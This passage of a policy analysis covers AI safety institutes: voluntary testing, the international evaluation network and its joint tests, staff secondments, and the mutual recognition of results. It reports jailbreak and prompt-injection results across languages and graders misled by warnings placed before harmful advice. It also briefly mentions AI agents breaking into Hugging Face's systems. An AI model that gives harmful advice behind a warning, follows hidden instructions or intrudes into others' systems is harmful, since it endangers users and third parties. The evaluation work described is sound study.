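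An institute could make such statements more useful by publishing a short notice with each test that names the model version, lists the risks examined, and states whether any serious problem remained at launch. AISI could also publish an annual count of the serious problems it reported and how many the developers fixed before release. Developers may object to being named, but even anonymous totals would be useful evidence of AISI's effect.

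### Whether voluntary testing is toothless

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders that, under voluntary transparency, companies would disclose only what they chose to. ARI (2026) calls for government-set safety standards and mandatory independent audits. In Britain, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposed making AISI the regulator and banning the pursuit of superintelligence.

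The British government defends the current system by pointing to AISI's close work with developers, including Anthropic, to make models safer. President Trump rejects the need for any new guardrails and says a strong and smart president is enough.

Voluntary testing has led developers to fix real weaknesses, so "toothless" is too harsh a description of the technical work. Developers probably made these fixes because doing so was a small burden compared with the embarrassment of leaving the weaknesses in place. Engineers may also be more open with an adviser than with a regulator. But it is much harder for a developer to act voluntarily on a finding that would cost it months of sales, and there is little evidence yet that an institute could persuade one to do so.

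Mandatory testing alone wouldn't solve this either. If a law required every developer to let AISI test its models but didn't specify what counted as failure, a developer could still launch after a bad result. AISI can measure how often a model attacks outsiders or how long its safeguards last, but its Frontier AI Trends Report deliberately makes no policy recommendations. Ministers or Parliament would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, preferably before a company's launch depends on the answer.

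## Working with other countries' institutes

People all over the world use the same few AI models, so institutes in different countries often have the same questions about them. The institutes can save effort by sharing methods, results, staff or access to models. Methods are the easiest to share, and access is the hardest.

### What institutes can share

An institute can usually publish its testing software without revealing anything sensitive. International tests have used both Inspect, AISI's free package, and Moonshot, a similar one from Singapore. Test questions are more sensitive, because those about biological weapons could help an attacker and publishing any question can contaminate later results. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a Canadian proposal for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators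 would explain their aims and methods as openly as possible but withhold dangerous test data and details of jailbreaks.

Results are harder to share because developers provide unreleased models in confidence. AISI might discover a weakness that matters to Canada but not be free to pass it on. Some findings also draw on classified knowledge of weapons, and security vetting limits which foreign colleagues can come to work on them.

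An institute can't pass on its access to a developer's model to another institute. Japan's institute, for example, would need its own agreement with OpenAI to test an unreleased OpenAI model, and even then the US government could block access. In June 2026, a US export order barred all foreign nationals from accessing two Anthropic models.

Rivalry can interfere with all four kinds of sharing. Because the US centre also has to promote American innovation, it has a reason to delay telling other countries about a flaw in an American product.

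### The International Network

National institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, after an agreement at the Seoul summit that May. According to its *Mission Statement* (2024), the members are technical bodies that want to help governments understand and reduce the risks of advanced AI. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

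On 9 December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego the week before, the British government announced that the group had been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already removed "safety" from their own names, and the network's new name omits it too. Britain also became the network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

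The network works by consensus and can't give its members orders. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists eight points members agree on. For example, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and state how uncertain the results are. The members couldn't agree on what information evaluators should share, or whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced the same list, which suggests the United States was still taking part.

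In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would use the network's July meeting to publish best practice on evaluating models. The guidance appeared on time, when members met in Seoul. *Best Practice* (2026), published under the network's new initials, NAAIMES, is for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic marking.

Under the guidance, testers who compare models should always mark the answers the same way. But they may need to prompt each model differently, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look less capable than it is.

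NAAIMES also warns testers not to adjust their prompts on the questions used for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping the rest unseen. With a set of 200 questions, that might leave only 50 for the final test. A model that got 90% of those right would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the rule works better for large sets.

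The guidance does not cover tests of agents, safeguards or models' tendencies, or studies of how much a model helps a person. It also does not explain how to interpret results. It could help a new institute test a model's knowledge of chemistry, but not decide whether the model is dangerous. Members plan to work on agents next.

### The joint tests

AISI and its American counterpart published the results of joint tests of unreleased Anthropic and OpenAI models in late 2024. They tested both companies' safeguards in 2025, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Meanwhile, the network ran three exercises of its own, mainly to find out whether institutes that run the same test get the same result.

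| Exercise | Models | Who ran the models | What affected the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| **November 2024:** standard benchmarks | Llama 3.1 405B | US, UK and Singapore | Prompts, limits on answer length and the way software read the answers |
| **February 2025:** safeguards in ten languages | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Singapore, with repeats by Australia and Japan | Language, type of harm and the grader |
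| **July 2025:** agents | Several unnamed models | Singapore, UK, EU AI Office, Australia, France and South Korea | Choice of tasks, language, the grader and faults in the tests |

#### One model, three scores

On a set of school maths problems in the first exercise, Singapore scored Llama at 89.9%, while Britain and the United States scored it about 5 to 6 points higher. The three teams compared their code and records, and traced the gap to different limits on answer length and different ways of extracting the final answer. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

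On a reading test, the model scored 73.3 out of 100 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. The scores differed mainly because the American team chose to have the model reason step by step and spent longer improving the model's instructions. Each score was correct for that team's test conditions, but a government that saw only one could easily have misjudged the model.

#### Ten languages

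For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts that tested safeguards on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the two models gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, but within about 10–15%. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts.

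English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8 points below the highest-scoring language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

Another AI model graded the answers, and people fluent in each language then checked the grades. They disagreed with the grader on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. Most often, the tested model had begun with a warning but then given harmful advice, and the grader had accepted the answer because of the warning. The grader's errors could therefore be as large as the differences between languages that the exercise was meant to measure.

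Whether it was harmful to answer some questions also depended on the country. One question tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that this copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a helpful answer there would have been harmless.

#### Agents

In the third exercise, Singapore led tests of whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. The agents used only simulated tools, so they couldn't affect anybody outside the test. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent behaved safely in 33–57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14–35%. Each language had only one run of 156 tasks, which gives a margin of error of up to about eight percentage points either way, so small differences between languages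 may be due to chance.

Both agents resisted malicious instructions hidden in files or web pages better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team thinks this is because the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi, since they also failed more often to use their tools. If so, they will become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

Automatic grading was less reliable for agents than for chatbots. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, the two AI graders disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. Disagreement was greatest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In most languages the graders were too lenient, so without human checks the agents would have looked safer than they were, but in Mandarin both graders were stricter than people.

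Britain led the other half of the exercise, on hacking, and ran the tests with Australia and the EU AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms the Office's part. The teams gave two open models 119 tasks from two public benchmarks and changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results most, while changing the instructions or removing a single tool made no clear difference.

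The teams also varied *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is. Higher temperatures made one of the two models worse, but Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E in their results section and as Model F in their summary. The results section is more likely to be right, because there they give the statistics and explain that Model F's other settings limited its randomness. An institute that relied on the summary might adjust the wrong model.

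Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped either model. Newer models benefit from bigger budgets, so advice about settings can become outdated as new models come out.

Testers' mistakes caused some of the failures. The instructions for one task were to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this caused four of ten attempts to fail. The records showed signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. Not all of these faults caused the failures, but they probably made the scores too low.

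#### Who did the work

The members didn't have equal roles. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the published records of all three exercises and found that the institutes in charge also ran the models each time. It found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and designed the scoring. The United States didn't take part in the third exercise, though the teams used American software for some of the hacking tests.

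The records don't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted a larger role. Kenya's staff were among those best able to notice grading mistakes in Kiswahili, yet they had little control over the grader, and other small institutes could face the same problem. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. They found no joint exercise after July 2025, so the network's published tests cover none of the models that caused concern in 2026.

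### Britain and Australia

Two institutes can cooperate more closely than a large group can. On 25 May 2026, Britain and Australia announced a memorandum under which their institutes will share information on AI capabilities and risks, do joint research and develop testing methods. The memorandum followed a 2024 agreement on online safety, which covered subjects such as illegal content and age checks, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*.

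The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the deal will "open the door to staff exchanges". The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) doesn't mention exchanges, and says that Australia's institute was still being set up. An exchange therefore seemed possible but not yet planned. At first, AISI would probably do most of the teaching, and would have to spare experienced people for it.

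The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) includes exchanges of staff between the two countries' institutes and between non-governmental organisations. Each country pays its own costs. They have 30 days to name the officials in charge and 180 days to write a work plan. The agreement isn't legally binding, doesn't authorise sharing classified information, and lets either side leave with six months' notice.

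Suppose an Australian researcher spent a year at AISI on similar terms. Australia would keep paying her salary, so AISI would avoid the high cost of borrowing someone from a developer. She could help write a new cyber test and take the method home. But she would need a separate security arrangement to see classified work on weapons, and perhaps each developer's consent to test its unreleased models. The memorandum would make it easier to start discussing these permissions, but it wouldn't replace them.

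### Government and industry secondees

A secondee from another government avoids some of the problems of an industry secondee but brings others.

| | From another country's institute | From a developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Loyalty** | Has no company to protect, but works for a government with its own interests | Depends on the company for a salary, shares and a career |
| **Secrecy** | May already have a security clearance, but could take developers' secrets to a foreign state | Could take a rival's secrets back to the company |
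| **Skill** | Knows testing and perhaps national security, but may never have trained a frontier model | Knows how at least one developer trains and protects its current models |

A government secondee is usually the better choice for judging a particular company's model, because a bad result won't make her lose a job or reduce the value of her shares. But governments also want their own companies to succeed. An American official seconded to AISI might feel some pressure to judge an American model leniently, particularly if the US government was trying to sell it abroad.

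A secondee from the EU AI Office is a special case, because engineers might hide a flaw from an official whose office can fine their company. AISI could ask the official to work on methods instead, or agree with the EU in advance that she wouldn't use what she learned for investigations. That agreement would be awkward if she learned that a company was breaking EU law.

Exchanges between governments also do little to ease the shortage of people who have built frontier models, because they move experts between institutes without adding to the total.

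### Countries without a large developer

Most members of the network have no company that trains models as capable as the best American ones. They can pool specialists, language skills and computing power, but they need permission to test an unreleased American model. The dispute over British access in 2026 showed that even a well-funded institute can lose that permission.

In April 2026, Kendall said Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. She said AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview had made many countries keen to learn from it, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She insisted this wouldn't weaken Britain's relationship with the United States, where five companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power.

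The middle powers can already test open models without anyone's permission. If each studied a different risk and published its methods, together they could examine a model like Kimi K3 more thoroughly than any of them could alone. They could also share the cost of building cyber ranges. Because Germany isn't a separate member of the network, the middle powers would have to cooperate outside it or work through the EU.

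Pooling expertise helps less with closed American models. A group of countries could tell a developer that none of them would buy its products unless their institutes could test them first. That would be a stronger threat than Britain could make alone, but it would still fail against a US ban or a model that wasn't for sale abroad. The group would also have to stay united when a developer offered one member early access.

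### China

China isn't a member of the network, although it signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Its nearest equivalent to an institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in early 2025. It brings together existing universities and research centres, so it is less like AISI than the name suggests. Official sources give little information about how much testing the association does or whether the government acts on its results.

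Other institutes can still test China's open models without its help, but not the models that Chinese developers have yet to release.

After a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the US government announced on 25 September 2026 that the United States and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

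A channel like this could be valuable even if the two countries never share a test. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. The explanation would be more convincing if Chinese experts could check the records, but an American developer would be reluctant to show them.

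### Recognising or repeating a test

Under *mutual recognition*, one country accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests. Developers would like this because they could deal with one institute rather than ten. It would also save the institutes work and help small countries that can't afford a full evaluation. Neither the network's guidance nor Australia's agreement with Canada requires it.

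The network's first exercise is a good reason not to rely on recognition alone, because the mistake in Singapore's first maths score would probably have gone uncorrected if everyone had simply accepted the score.

Repeating an evaluation works best when the second institute uses its own tools. Suppose each of two institutes has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But if half of each institute's misses come from a fault in software they share, both will miss it about 11% of the time. Shared software makes results easier to compare, but it also makes institutes more likely to make the same mistake.

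An institute can check another institute's test without repeating all of it. It could accept the other institute's account of the model version and test method, then rerun a small sample of the tasks with its own software and read some of the original records. If the results differed, it could repeat the full test. Institutes would have to share their records as well as their scores, and developers would have to allow it.

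Accepting another institute's test results is also safer for some tests than for others. Japan has more reason to repeat a British test of safeguards than a British test of hacking, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Japanese, while a model that can take over a simulated company network in London can also do it in Tokyo.
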